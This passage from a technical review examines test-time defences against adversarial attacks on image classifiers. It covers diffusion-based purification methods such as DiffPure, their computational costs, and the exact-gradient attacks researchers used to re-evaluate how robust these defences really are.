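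Mao and colleagues also give a theorem that restoring the self-supervised signal raises the upper bound on classification accuracy, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. When Croce and colleagues attacked the defence using BPDA and 16 EOT runs per step, its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the static model. Fixing the random seed lowered the defence's accuracy to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about two points of the 58.4%.

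### How clean images passed for attacks

Many of the inflated figures came from how the defences were tested. Several developers ran AutoAttack on the static model and then tested the defended model on the output, including images that AutoAttack had left unperturbed. If the static model classifies 85% of clean images correctly and 54% under attack, AutoAttack returns 69 of every 100 images unchanged, 15 because the model already misclassified them and 54 because the attack found no adversarial example. Only the remaining 31 contain a perturbation.

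Those 31 are also weaker than they could be. AutoAttack does not increase the model's confidence in the wrong class after finding an error, so many of its images may lie just across the decision boundary. A defence that changes every image slightly can move some of them back to the correct side while causing few clean images to be misclassified.

Croce and colleagues fixed both problems by transferring the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, even if it had not fooled the static model. The table shows how the measured robust accuracy of three defences fell as the test improved.

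| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack's output, transferred | Highest-loss perturbations, transferred | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% | – |
| Hedge defence | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Contrastive reversal | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% |

The correction alone erased the neural ODE's gain, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The other two defences still seemed to help by three to five points until Croce and colleagues attacked them directly. Those points may be real protection against an attacker who prepares perturbations on the static model and doesn't know that a defence exists.

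On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AID-purifier kept 62.0% accuracy against transferred perturbations but 29.1% against a defence-aware attack. A longer attack lowered this to 25.0%. The static model had 10.5%, so the purifier helped. But Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from a static model using ordinary adversarial training on the same data, so the purifier's gain looks like compensation for a badly trained classifier.

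### The score-based purifier

Of the nine defences, only the score-based purifier has a gain too large to dismiss. It averages a classifier's predictions over ten denoised copies of the image. The classifier had ordinary training and is not robust on its own.

Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 69.7%, and their strongest attack combined EOT with BPDA, replacing the purification with the identity function when computing gradients. This approximation was unnecessary because the purification consists only of forward passes through a network, so an attacker can differentiate through all ten steps. Croce and colleagues did so, averaging each gradient over 200 runs to reduce the noise. With ten attack steps, they lowered robust accuracy to 33.7%, which varied by about half a point between repeats.

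That attack needed about 2,000 computationally intensive runs of the defence per image. The extra work at inference therefore increased the computation needed for an attack, but the defender still uses 176 times the normal computation on every query. Ten steps is also a short attack by the standards of this literature, and a longer one might well lower the measured robustness. Diffusion purifiers develop the same idea with much stronger generative models.

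### Adapting the model instead of the image

Defences that change the model did no better. Closed-loop control adds a vector $u_i$ to each layer's activations and adjusts these vectors by gradient descent to make the activations look more like those of clean training images. Its developers argued that a defence-aware attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive every $u_i$ to zero and also differentiate through the optimisation.

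An attack can succeed without differentiating through the defence's optimisation. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its vectors, treated them as constants and took the gradient of the final forward pass alone. This reduced accuracy under the same 20-step PGD attack from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%. However, the defence's published code and paper omitted some settings, so Croce and colleagues had to search for a configuration that roughly matched the original results.

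Dent, which adjusts normalisation layers to make predictions more confident, was not among the nine. Wang and colleagues measured its computation at 3.6 times that of the static model for one step and 25.9 times for ten. They presented the number of steps as a way to trade computation for robustness. On one adversarially trained classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.4% without the defence to 46.5% with one step, 57.7% with three and 64.4% with six.

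Chen and colleagues tested the six-step version of Dent on the same classifier and got 39.1%, against 39.7% for the static model. Across seven classifiers, Dent changed robust accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.4 points, so the robustness its steps had seemed to add was mainly resistance to AutoAttack. Ordinary PGD on the static model was about as effective as their specialised methods, provided that it aimed for high-confidence errors. Much as in the anti-adversary case, this is probably because Dent makes the model more confident, which changes nothing if the model is already confident in the wrong class.

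Runtime masking and cleansing, another defence in their study, retrains the network for every test image on the most similar examples from a stored adversarial training set. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 44.3% to 77.9%. Chen and colleagues' attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 39.6%, below the static model's 44.3%.

The exception was their own proposal, adversarial retraining on each batch, which raised robust accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1%, the largest gain on an already robust static model in either evaluation. But the defender must train a new network from scratch for every batch. Even an operator who can process queries in bulk would need to value a gain of about nine points very highly to justify that much computation.

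### What Croce and colleagues recommend

No single attack was best against all nine defences, so Croce and colleagues doubt that a standard test could replace judgement. They give a checklist instead:

1. Transfer perturbations from the static model, and from other robust models, including those that raised the loss without causing an error.
2. Run black-box attacks, one that reads scores and one that reads only labels, on both the static and the defended model.
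3. Attack the complete defence with gradients wherever possible, using several loss functions and restarts.
4. If gradients fail, try BPDA with more than one approximation, including the intermediate images.
5. Average over randomness with EOT, or fix the random seed.
6. Design an attack for the specific defence, and be suspicious if it does worse than attacks that ignore the defence.

They also ask developers to weigh any gain in robustness against the computation it takes. The original papers rarely made this comparison, which matters even when their robustness figures are right.

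None of the nine defences did better than a good static model, but Croce and colleagues still call the approach a promising line of research. A defence that can change its input or parameters has more freedom than a static model, and similar methods had already helped with natural disturbances such as noise and blur.

### The low-entropy method of 2025

In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) built on SOAP, already aware of Croce and colleagues' evaluation. Their method, REAL, is based on the observation that classifiers tend to be very confident when an attack fools them, so the prediction has low entropy. On clean images, a low-entropy prediction is usually right.

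REAL therefore works in two stages. It first changes the image to raise the entropy of the prediction, which draws a confidently misclassified image back towards the decision boundary. It then lowers the entropy, with the aim of moving the image into the correct class. This avoids the flaw of the anti-adversary defence, because an image that has returned to the boundary can then cross it. Both stages also lower SOAP's auxiliary loss.

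The weight on each stage depends on the entropy $V$, scaled between 0 and 1. The first stage has weight $\alpha(1-V)^2$ and the second $\alpha V^2$, so the most confident predictions get the strongest push towards uncertainty. REAL repeats the two stages up to five times, but stops early once the auxiliary loss falls below a threshold and either the entropy is also low or the predicted label has changed. For some auxiliary tasks, it also skips images that look clean from the start.

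On CIFAR-10 with a small network, REAL raised SOAP's worst accuracy over seven standard attacks from 51.0% to 58.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 78.8%. With REAL, accuracy was 70.5% under AutoAttack and 58.3% under the one-step FGSM attack. This is the same warning sign as in SOAP's original tests, because AutoAttack combines four strong attacks and should lower accuracy at least as much as a single gradient step.

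To their credit, Ma and colleagues also ran the attack that had broken SOAP, with gradients averaged over the intermediate images. The results are far more modest:

| Network | No defence | SOAP | SOAP with REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (smaller) | 4.0% | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (larger) | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.5% |

Ma and colleagues stress REAL's gains of 15 and 9 points over SOAP. On the larger network, though, SOAP alone did worse than no defence, and SOAP with REAL was only 3.3 points better than the undefended model. Adding REAL also raised the time per image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds when they processed one image at a time. If SOAP took 518 times as long as plain classification in their set-up too, SOAP with REAL would take more than 2,000 times as long.

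Even these figures may be too high. Ma and colleagues took the attack's settings from the evaluation of SOAP and did not report tuning it to the two entropy stages or the stopping rule. They suggest that REAL does better because the alternation makes it harder for an attacker to find the right gradient direction, which is close to a description of obfuscated gradients. They also ran a separate defence-aware attack that added entropy to the attacker's objective. It worked best at a moderate weight on the entropy term. They took this sensitivity as a sign of robustness, but an attacker can try several weights and keep the best.

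REAL's other results rely on the older kind of test. REAL raised the worst accuracy from 16.0% to 29.8% when combined with contrastive reversal on a classifier without adversarial training. The 16.0% starting point suggests that most of the robustness in Mao and colleagues' original results came from the adversarially trained model underneath. Ma and colleagues also added REAL to the score-based purifier and reported at least 92% under every standard attack. They list the purifier without REAL at between 73% and 92%, although Croce and colleagues had measured 33.7% three years earlier. They report no defence-aware attack on the combination.

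## What does purification with a generative model cost?

The score-based purifier, the only early defence that greatly improved robustness, used a model of what natural images look like. Later purifiers use stronger generative models and usually far more network passes. DiffPure, the best known of them, takes about ten seconds to clean a small CIFAR-10 image. Without purification, the classifier labels the same image in 0.05 seconds.

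### Searching a generator for a matching image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator $G$, which turns a short vector of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. Defense-GAN, a purifier from 2018, uses the generator as a filter. It takes the incoming image $x_a$ and searches by gradient descent for the code whose image comes closest to it:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \; \|G(z) - x_a\|_2 .$$

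The classifier then labels $G(z^{*})$ instead of $x_a$. The generator learned only from clean images, so in principle it cannot reproduce an adversarial perturbation. Every step of the search takes one forward and one backward pass through the generator. The search can also get stuck on a poor match, and restarting it from several random codes multiplies the computation.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several purifiers of this type, known in the literature as "GAN inversion". These purifiers used StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, to protect a classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. One purifier ran 500 steps of search. Another replaced the search with an encoder, a network that guesses the code in one pass, and a third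 searched for 500 steps from the encoder's guess. The paper also tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses and rebuilds an image without any search, and its own method, DiffPure. The attacker used BPDA with EOT and a budget of 16/255.

| Purifier | Iterative steps | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, then search | 500 | 93.7% | 0.8% |
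| VAE | none | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Search only | 500 | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| Encoder only | none | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure, less noise | 400 | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| DiffPure, more noise | 500 | 87.6% | 59.1% |

Adding 500 steps of search to the encoder removed nearly all of its robustness, probably because the search minimises the distance to the incoming image, including its perturbation. A longer search therefore recovers more of the attack as well as more of the face. Consistent with this explanation, the three purifiers that reproduced clean images best, judging by the classifier's accuracy, had almost no robustness. One of them was the VAE, which does no search. With a second classifier, for eyeglasses, robust accuracy similarly fell from 75.0% with the encoder alone to 26.4% after the search.

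Part of the encoder's lead may come from the attack, because BPDA's identity approximation works well for a purifier that copies its input closely but less well for the encoder. Since the encoder is an ordinary network, an attacker could differentiate through it exactly, which might lower the 40.4%. A lower figure for the encoder wouldn't strengthen the case for searching, which had already failed under the weaker attack.

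### DiffPure step by step

At its higher noise setting, DiffPure took as many steps as the GAN search and kept far more robustness. Unlike the search, it is designed to destroy detail before rebuilding the image.

Researchers train a diffusion model on images covered with varying amounts of noise, so that it learns to remove noise a little at a time. Time $t$ runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), and to generate a new picture the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and works back to 0. DiffPure takes the incoming image only part of the way towards noise, to a chosen time $t^{*}$. It does this in a single calculation:

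$$x(t^{*}) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^{*})}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^{*})}\; \epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds},$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\beta$ is the rate at which noise comes in. As $t^{*}$ grows, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise takes over.

The second stage runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^{*}$ to 0 in steps of 0.001. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable as a natural image. The solver moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier then labels the result. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs retraining, so a defender can combine two downloaded models.

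With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, setting $t^{*}=0.1$ multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift each pixel by at most about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise's standard deviation is more than five times the largest shift the attacker can make.

The noise added during purification is independent at each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, but the attacker coordinates the changes across all of them. Along the direction of the attack, the perturbation can still be about ten standard deviations of the noise. The noise therefore hides the perturbation without erasing it, and the defence's robustness depends largely on whether the denoiser restores it.

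### Why $t^{*}$ is a compromise

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, as measured by the KL divergence. This is an argument for a large $t^{*}$, although the theorem does not show how much noise is enough against a given attack. A second theorem limits how far the purified image can end up from the original clean one. With high probability,

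$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\epsilon_a\|}_{\text{attack}} \;+\; \underbrace{C_\delta \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}}_{\text{random noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{C_s\,\gamma}_{\text{denoising network}} .$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation and $\gamma$ is half the integral of $\beta$ from 0 to $t^{*}$. The constant $C_\delta$ grows with the number of pixels, and $C_s$ bounds the size of the network's output. The last two terms grow with $t^{*}$ because more noise destroys more of the image, and the model has to generate a replacement.

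The bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^{*}=0.1$, the middle term alone is about 27, nearly eight times the length of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The bound is also smallest at $t^{*}=0$, where DiffPure does nothing, so it supports limiting the noise but doesn't show that purification helps.

On CIFAR-10, raising $t^{*}$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised robust accuracy under BPDA from 77.4% to 81.4%. Stronger attacks have since cut these robust accuracy figures heavily. The best $t^{*}$ was between 0.075 and 0.1 against attacks that limit the change in pixel values, and 0.15 against an attack that bends the image slightly instead of recolouring it.

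Purification also seems to need more noise against a stronger attack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked a version of the purifier that removes all the noise in five large steps. Its robust accuracy rose as $t^{*}$ increased to 0.2 and fell beyond that.

### Why $t^{*}$ also sets the running time

With a step size of 0.001, DiffPure needs $1000\,t^{*}$ denoising steps, each of which takes one pass through the diffusion network. Nie and colleagues timed it on a single image, using one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017:

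| $t^{*}$ | Denoising steps | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0.055 s | 0.062 s |
| 0.05 | 50 | 5.12 s (93×) | 5.58 s (90×) |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10.56 s (190×) | 11.13 s (179×) |
| 0.15 | 150 | 15.36 s (278×) | 17.14 s (276×) |

Subtracting the classifier's own time and dividing by the number of steps gives the time per step. For CIFAR-10 at $t^{*}=0.10$ it is

$$\frac{10.56 - 0.055}{100} \approx 0.105 \text{ seconds},$$

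and the other five settings give between 0.101 and 0.114 seconds. The total is therefore close to $0.1 \times 1000\,t^{*}$ seconds, and the classifier's share hardly matters. One after another, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take about 29 hours with the defence at $t^{*}=0.10$ and nine minutes without it. Nie and colleagues concede that the method is unsuitable for real-time tasks.

A step takes almost the same time on both datasets, which is odd because the ImageNet model works on 256 by 256 images, with 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. The GPU was probably almost idle during the CIFAR-10 runs, with fixed overheads taking up most of each step. If so, purifying many small images together would greatly improve throughput, though not latency.

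The running time for a given $t^{*}$ depends on the step size. Nie and colleagues tried steps ten times smaller, which would take ten times as long, and found that robust accuracy barely changed. A defender can also remove the same noise in fewer, larger steps, as Lee and Kim did and most faster purifiers do.

### Purifying several times

The guided diffusion model for purification (GDMP, 2022) repeats the whole cycle of adding noise and removing it. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists GDMP's original settings against PGD as four rounds of 36 denoising steps each. That makes 144 network passes, compared with 100 for DiffPure at $t^{*}=0.1$. On an A100, a newer GPU than the V100, Sun and colleagues measured 5.17 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for GDMP and 3.93 for DiffPure, so running time rose roughly in line with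 the number of passes.

GDMP's "guidance" adds a pull towards the incoming image at every denoising step, to preserve the content. Lee and Kim found that it makes the defence less robust. When they attacked GDMP with gradients through a shortened version of the defence, robust accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with guidance based on squared pixel differences, and 6.9% with guidance based on a measure of structural similarity. Accuracy on clean images rose from 87.7% without guidance to 90.0% and 93.8% respectively. As in the GAN experiment, staying close to the input preserved the attack as well as the content.

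Lee and Kim kept the repetition and dropped the guidance. They observed that robust accuracy rises with the number of rounds while clean accuracy falls, and that small amounts of noise work best in the early rounds. Their purifier, gradual noise scheduling, uses eight rounds on CIFAR-10: four of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 125. Together these take 470 network passes. The defence runs all eight rounds ten times with fresh noise and combines the predictions, for 4,700 passes per image.

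In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, gradual noise scheduling had robust accuracy nine points higher than DiffPure but used 47 times as many passes. The method's ten repeated runs probably contribute little to that gain. When Lee and Kim varied only the number of runs, more runs improved accuracy on clean images, by eight points in one setting, but barely changed robust accuracy. An operator who cares mainly about attacks could try dropping the repetition first.

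Sun and colleagues timed gradual noise scheduling at 14.9 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 35.1 seconds on ImageNet, where it needs 620 steps per run. At that speed, 100 ImageNet images take almost an hour. These times may be too low, because they amount to 0.03 and 0.06 seconds per step, about the same as for DiffPure on the same GPU, which suggests that they cover one run instead of ten. Processing ten copies of an image in parallel on the GPU might add little time for small images, but would probably add more for large ones.

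### Guiding the denoiser with the classifier

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, tried to protect the content in another way. A denoiser that knows nothing about classes can carry an image across a decision boundary, for example by turning a frog into something more like a bird. Their method, COUP, adds the classifier's confidence to the direction in which the image moves:

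$$\underbrace{s_\theta(x,t)}_{\text{towards natural images}} + \;\lambda\, \underbrace{\nabla_x \log \max_y \hat{p}(y \mid x)}_{\text{away from the decision boundary}},$$

where $s_\theta$ is the diffusion network's estimate, $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's probability and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the guidance. The best weight in their tests was 1. COUP also skips the initial noise and relies on the fresh noise in each denoising step. This saves almost no time, because adding the initial noise takes a single calculation.

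COUP's guidance requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier at every step. On a V100 at $t^{*}=0.10$, COUP took 7.66 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and DiffPure took 5.77. Across three values of $t^{*}$, the guidance added 17 to 19 milliseconds per step. A forward pass through the classifier alone takes 6 milliseconds, so the increase is about what a forward pass, a somewhat slower backward pass and some overhead would add.

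It is less clear how much this time improves robustness. Like the anti-adversary defence, the guidance reinforces the current prediction, so after a successful attack only the denoising can correct it. Zhang and colleagues report 73.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.6% for DiffPure, on 512 images. At that sample size, the standard error of each figure is about two points. They give no error bars because a single AutoAttack evaluation took 18 days on two A100 GPUs, which also makes small improvements hard to confirm.

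### Choosing the noise for each image

With a fixed $t^{*}$, clean and attacked images receive the same amount of noise. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the classifier labels a picture of a dog "frog" after purification with 100 steps of noise, but "dog" with 60. Their method, SSNI, estimates how far each image is from the clean data and adjusts the noise accordingly.

The estimate uses the score, the gradient of the log-probability that a diffusion model learns. An image in an improbable region tends to have a long gradient, and Sun and colleagues found that the average length grew with the size of the attack. SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels and takes the length $n(x)$ of the result. One version then sets the noise level to

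$$t(x) = \frac{t^{*} + b}{1 + e^{-(n(x)-\mu)/\tau}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length over 5,000 clean images, $\tau$ controls how sharply the noise rises and $b$ allows heavily perturbed images to receive more than the usual $t^{*}$. An average clean image gets half the maximum.

On CIFAR-10, this version raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 93.3% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, even though the attacker knew about the adjustment. Since most queries to a real service are harmless, an operator may value this gain more than a similar gain in robust accuracy.

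SSNI increased the time per image from 3.93 to 4.47 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.98 to 14.44 seconds on ImageNet, even though less noise should need fewer denoising steps. Computing the score takes extra network passes. Either these took longer than the skipped denoising steps would have, or the code did not run fewer steps when the noise level was lower. Sun and colleagues call the adjustment "lightweight", which is fair for CIFAR-10 but hard to accept for ImageNet, where the time rose by 61%.

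### Optimising the image directly

ScoreOpt drops the gradual denoising. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, use the diffusion model to define a loss and then improve the image by gradient descent. The loss relies on the fact that a diffusion model can estimate the clean image from a noisy one in a single pass, though less accurately than in many. Writing $D_\theta$ for this one-pass denoiser, the basic loss is

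$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \big\| D_\theta(x + \sigma_t \epsilon;\, t) - x \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise at time $t$. If the denoiser returns roughly the image it started from, the loss is low, and if it keeps "correcting" the image, the loss is high. Each step picks a noise level, adds noise, denoises once and moves the image to reduce the difference.

Running this for too long lowered both clean and robust accuracy, because the image drifted towards a typical picture and lost its own content. A penalty on the distance from the incoming image kept clean accuracy high but sharply reduced robust accuracy, much as GDMP's guidance did. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare denoised versions of the two images:

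$$\big\| D_\theta(x + \sigma_t \epsilon_1;\, t) - D_\theta(x_a + \sigma_t \epsilon_2;\, t) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Denoising should remove much of the perturbation from $x_a$ before the comparison, so the image can stay close to the content without reproducing the attack. With this term, both accuracies levelled off as the number of steps grew. A variant of the method optimises the noisy image instead and denoises it once at the end.

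A ScoreOpt step takes about twice as long as a denoising step, as expected, since it adds a backward pass of similar length. On a TITAN RTX, a high-end workstation GPU, 100 denoising steps took 3.34 seconds per image and five took 0.19. Five ScoreOpt steps should therefore take about 0.4 seconds, roughly a ninth of the time for 100 denoising steps. Five steps were enough for the tests with BPDA, but Zhang and colleagues ran 20 for the stronger attack, which used gradients through an approximation of the defence. Those 20 steps should take about 1.3 seconds, more than a third of the time for 100 denoising steps.

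The comparison with 100 denoising steps also exaggerates ScoreOpt's speed advantage. In the same paper, an ordinary diffusion purifier on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) had 47.7% robust accuracy under BPDA with ten denoising steps and 47.9% with 80. Ten steps take 0.33 seconds, slightly less than five steps of ScoreOpt. ScoreOpt's advantage in that test was therefore mainly its higher robust accuracy, about 67% with three steps, rather than its speed.

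### Comparing the times

Measurements of the same defence differ even on the same type of GPU. In the COUP paper, DiffPure at $t^{*}=0.10$ took about half as long as Nie and colleagues had measured, but the bare classifier took about a ninth as long. DiffPure's slowdown relative to the bare classifier is therefore around 960 times in the COUP paper and 190 times in Nie and colleagues' measurements, so the table gives seconds per image.

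The GDMP entry in the table is hard to explain. Sun and colleagues say GDMP uses a single round of 45 steps on ImageNet, which should take under three seconds at DiffPure's pace, but they measured 11.27 seconds. They may have timed a longer version of GDMP.

| Method | Data | Steps per run | Seconds per image | GPU and batch size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.055 | V100, one image | Nie and colleagues |
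| DiffPure, $t^{*}=0.10$ | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10.56 | V100, one image | Nie and colleagues |
| DiffPure, $t^{*}=0.10$ | ImageNet | 100 | 11.13 | V100, one image | Nie and colleagues |
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.006 | V100, one image | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
| DiffPure, $t^{*}=0.10$ | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 5.77 | V100, one image | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
| COUP, $t^{*}=0.10$ | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 7.66 | V100, one image | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
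| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 3.93 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| DiffPure with SSNI | CIFAR-10 | varies | 4.47 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 144 | 5.17 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| Gradual noise scheduling | CIFAR-10 | 470 | 14.90 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 150 | 8.98 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
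| DiffPure with SSNI | ImageNet | varies | 14.44 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| GDMP | ImageNet | 45 (listed) | 11.27 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| Gradual noise scheduling | ImageNet | 620 | 35.09 | A100, one image | Sun and colleagues |
| Ordinary denoising | CIFAR | 100 | 3.34 | TITAN RTX, batch size not given | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |
| ScoreOpt | CIFAR | 5 | about 0.4 | TITAN RTX, batch size not given | estimated from Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |
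| ScoreOpt | CIFAR | 20 | about 1.3 | TITAN RTX, batch size not given | estimated from Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |

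## How robust is diffusion purification when the attacker can compute exact gradients?

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 and reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10, using a conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Researchers have since reduced that figure to between 43% and 47% by finding better ways to differentiate through the 100 denoising steps of the same defence. The static model of Mądry and colleagues achieves about the same accuracy without purification.

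### Memory and time for one attack

Let $h_0$ be the image after DiffPure has added noise, and let $h_{k+1} = D_k(h_k, z_k)$ be the image after the next denoising step, where $z_k$ is fresh random noise. After $N$ steps the classifier labels $h_N$. To find out how the loss $L$ depends on the original image, the attacker works backwards through the chain:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = \left(\frac{\partial D_k}{\partial h_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{k+1}}, \qquad k = N-1, \dots, 0 .$$

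Each of these products requires the diffusion network's activations from step $k$. Ordinary backpropagation stores the activations of all $N$ steps, so the attacker's memory use, unlike the defender's, grows in proportion to $N$.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured memory use on a 48 GB GPU with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary backpropagation took 14.5 GB for five denoising steps, 23.7 GB for ten and 38.8 GB for 20, and ran out of memory at 30. If the trend continued, 100 steps would need between 170 and 190 GB.

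The attack also takes a lot of time. DiffPure is random, so the attacker also needs EOT, here with about 20 runs per attack step. With 100 attack steps, one image requires

$$100 \text{ denoising steps} \times 20 \text{ runs} \times 100 \text{ attack steps} = 200{,}000$$

forward passes through the diffusion network, and as many backward passes. The defender needs 100 forward passes for the same image. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used 200 attack steps and counted 400,000 network calls per image.

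### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The gradient then satisfies a second differential equation, which can be solved numerically from the final image back to the start, recomputing the intermediate images instead of storing them. Memory use therefore stays the same however many steps the defence takes.

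The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but the solver takes finite steps, so the images it re-creates differ slightly from those the purifier produced, and the errors build up. Lee and Kim tested how much this matters on a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising and takes only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy was 70.5% when the attack used the adjoint method and 36.0% when it used the exact gradient.

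The gap was smaller on the stable neural ODE, where attacking with the exact gradient lowered robust accuracy from 57.8% to 49.3%, below the static model's 53.7%.

The adjoint method does not save time either. In Du, Hill and Cai (2026), *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, it took 23 minutes per image against DiffPure, compared with 18 minutes for an exact gradient on the same hardware. It also hardly worked, leaving accuracy at 88% when accuracy on clean images was 93%. (The paper gives the sample as 100 images, but its percentages fit 60.)

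### Attacking a shorter copy of the defence

Lee and Kim proposed a simpler approach. The attacker builds a copy of the purifier, which they called a surrogate process, that removes the noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker then computes the copy's gradient by ordinary backpropagation and submits the resulting image to the full defence.

An attack that used a 20-step copy of DiffPure's 100-step purification process reduced its robust accuracy to 46.8%. Shorter copies gave weaker attacks, leaving robust accuracy at 50.1% with ten steps and 62.9% with four. The 40 GB GPU used in the experiments could not hold more than 20 steps.

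The better gradient explains only part of the fall from 70.6%. Lee and Kim also replaced AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had used, with plain PGD. Comparing all four combinations shows that the attacker needed both changes:

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| 20-step copy | 63.6% | 46.8% |

An attack on a random defence can stop improving an image too early, because a single unlucky purification makes the attack look successful. This probably explains more of the gap than the number of steps, which was 200 for PGD and 100 for AutoAttack. Du and colleagues plotted the loss for one image and found it was much lower at the first misclassification than later in the attack. When they kept the version of each image with the highest loss, rather than the first misclassified one, AutoAttack's version of PGD did about as well as plain PGD (42.8%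 and 41.8%).

### DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues reduced their attack's memory use by saving only the intermediate images during the forward run. The attack then recomputes the activations for one short segment of the chain at a time, passes the gradient back through that segment and frees the memory. For a batch of 16 images, it used 2.9 GB at 30 denoising steps and 3.9 GB at 1,000.

They also worried that the gradient would vanish or explode over thousands of network layers, so they added a second term to the attacker's objective:

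$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x_t')\,\big].$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while DiffPure is adding noise, $x_t'$ is the image at time $t$ while it is removing noise, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\alpha(t)$ is a weight. If the denoiser worked perfectly, the two images would follow the same distribution. Pushing them apart makes the denoiser reconstruct the wrong picture and gives the attacker a useful signal from the middle of the chain as well as the end.

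DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.9%, but the result depended considerably on the weight $\lambda$. Robust accuracy was 54.7% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 53.1% with $\lambda = 10$, which suggests that the classification loss alone worked poorly in DiffAttack's implementation. The likely reason is that the gradient is not exact, since Du and colleagues read the published code and found that it still uses the adjoint method for DiffPure.

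### Gradient checkpointing

Du and colleagues use the same idea of recomputing activations, known as gradient checkpointing, but apply it to the exact gradient of the ordinary classification loss:

1. Run the purification forwards, saving each intermediate image $h_k$ and its noise $z_k$ and discarding the activations.
2. Go to the last step and repeat it from the saved image with the saved noise, this time keeping the activations.
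3. Use them to pass the gradient back through that one step, then discard them.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original image.

The attacker has to save the noise, because fresh noise would produce a different chain. An intermediate CIFAR-10 image and its noise take about 25 kilobytes, whereas Kang and colleagues measured around 100 megabytes of activations per image for one step.

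Recomputing requires an extra forward pass for every step. Kang and colleagues measured almost no slowdown from this, while Du and colleagues found that it doubled the time on a different purifier. The total time is manageable in either case. Kang and colleagues' timings imply about 18 minutes per image for 20 runs and 100 attack steps, and Du and colleagues report the same time, though on different GPUs.

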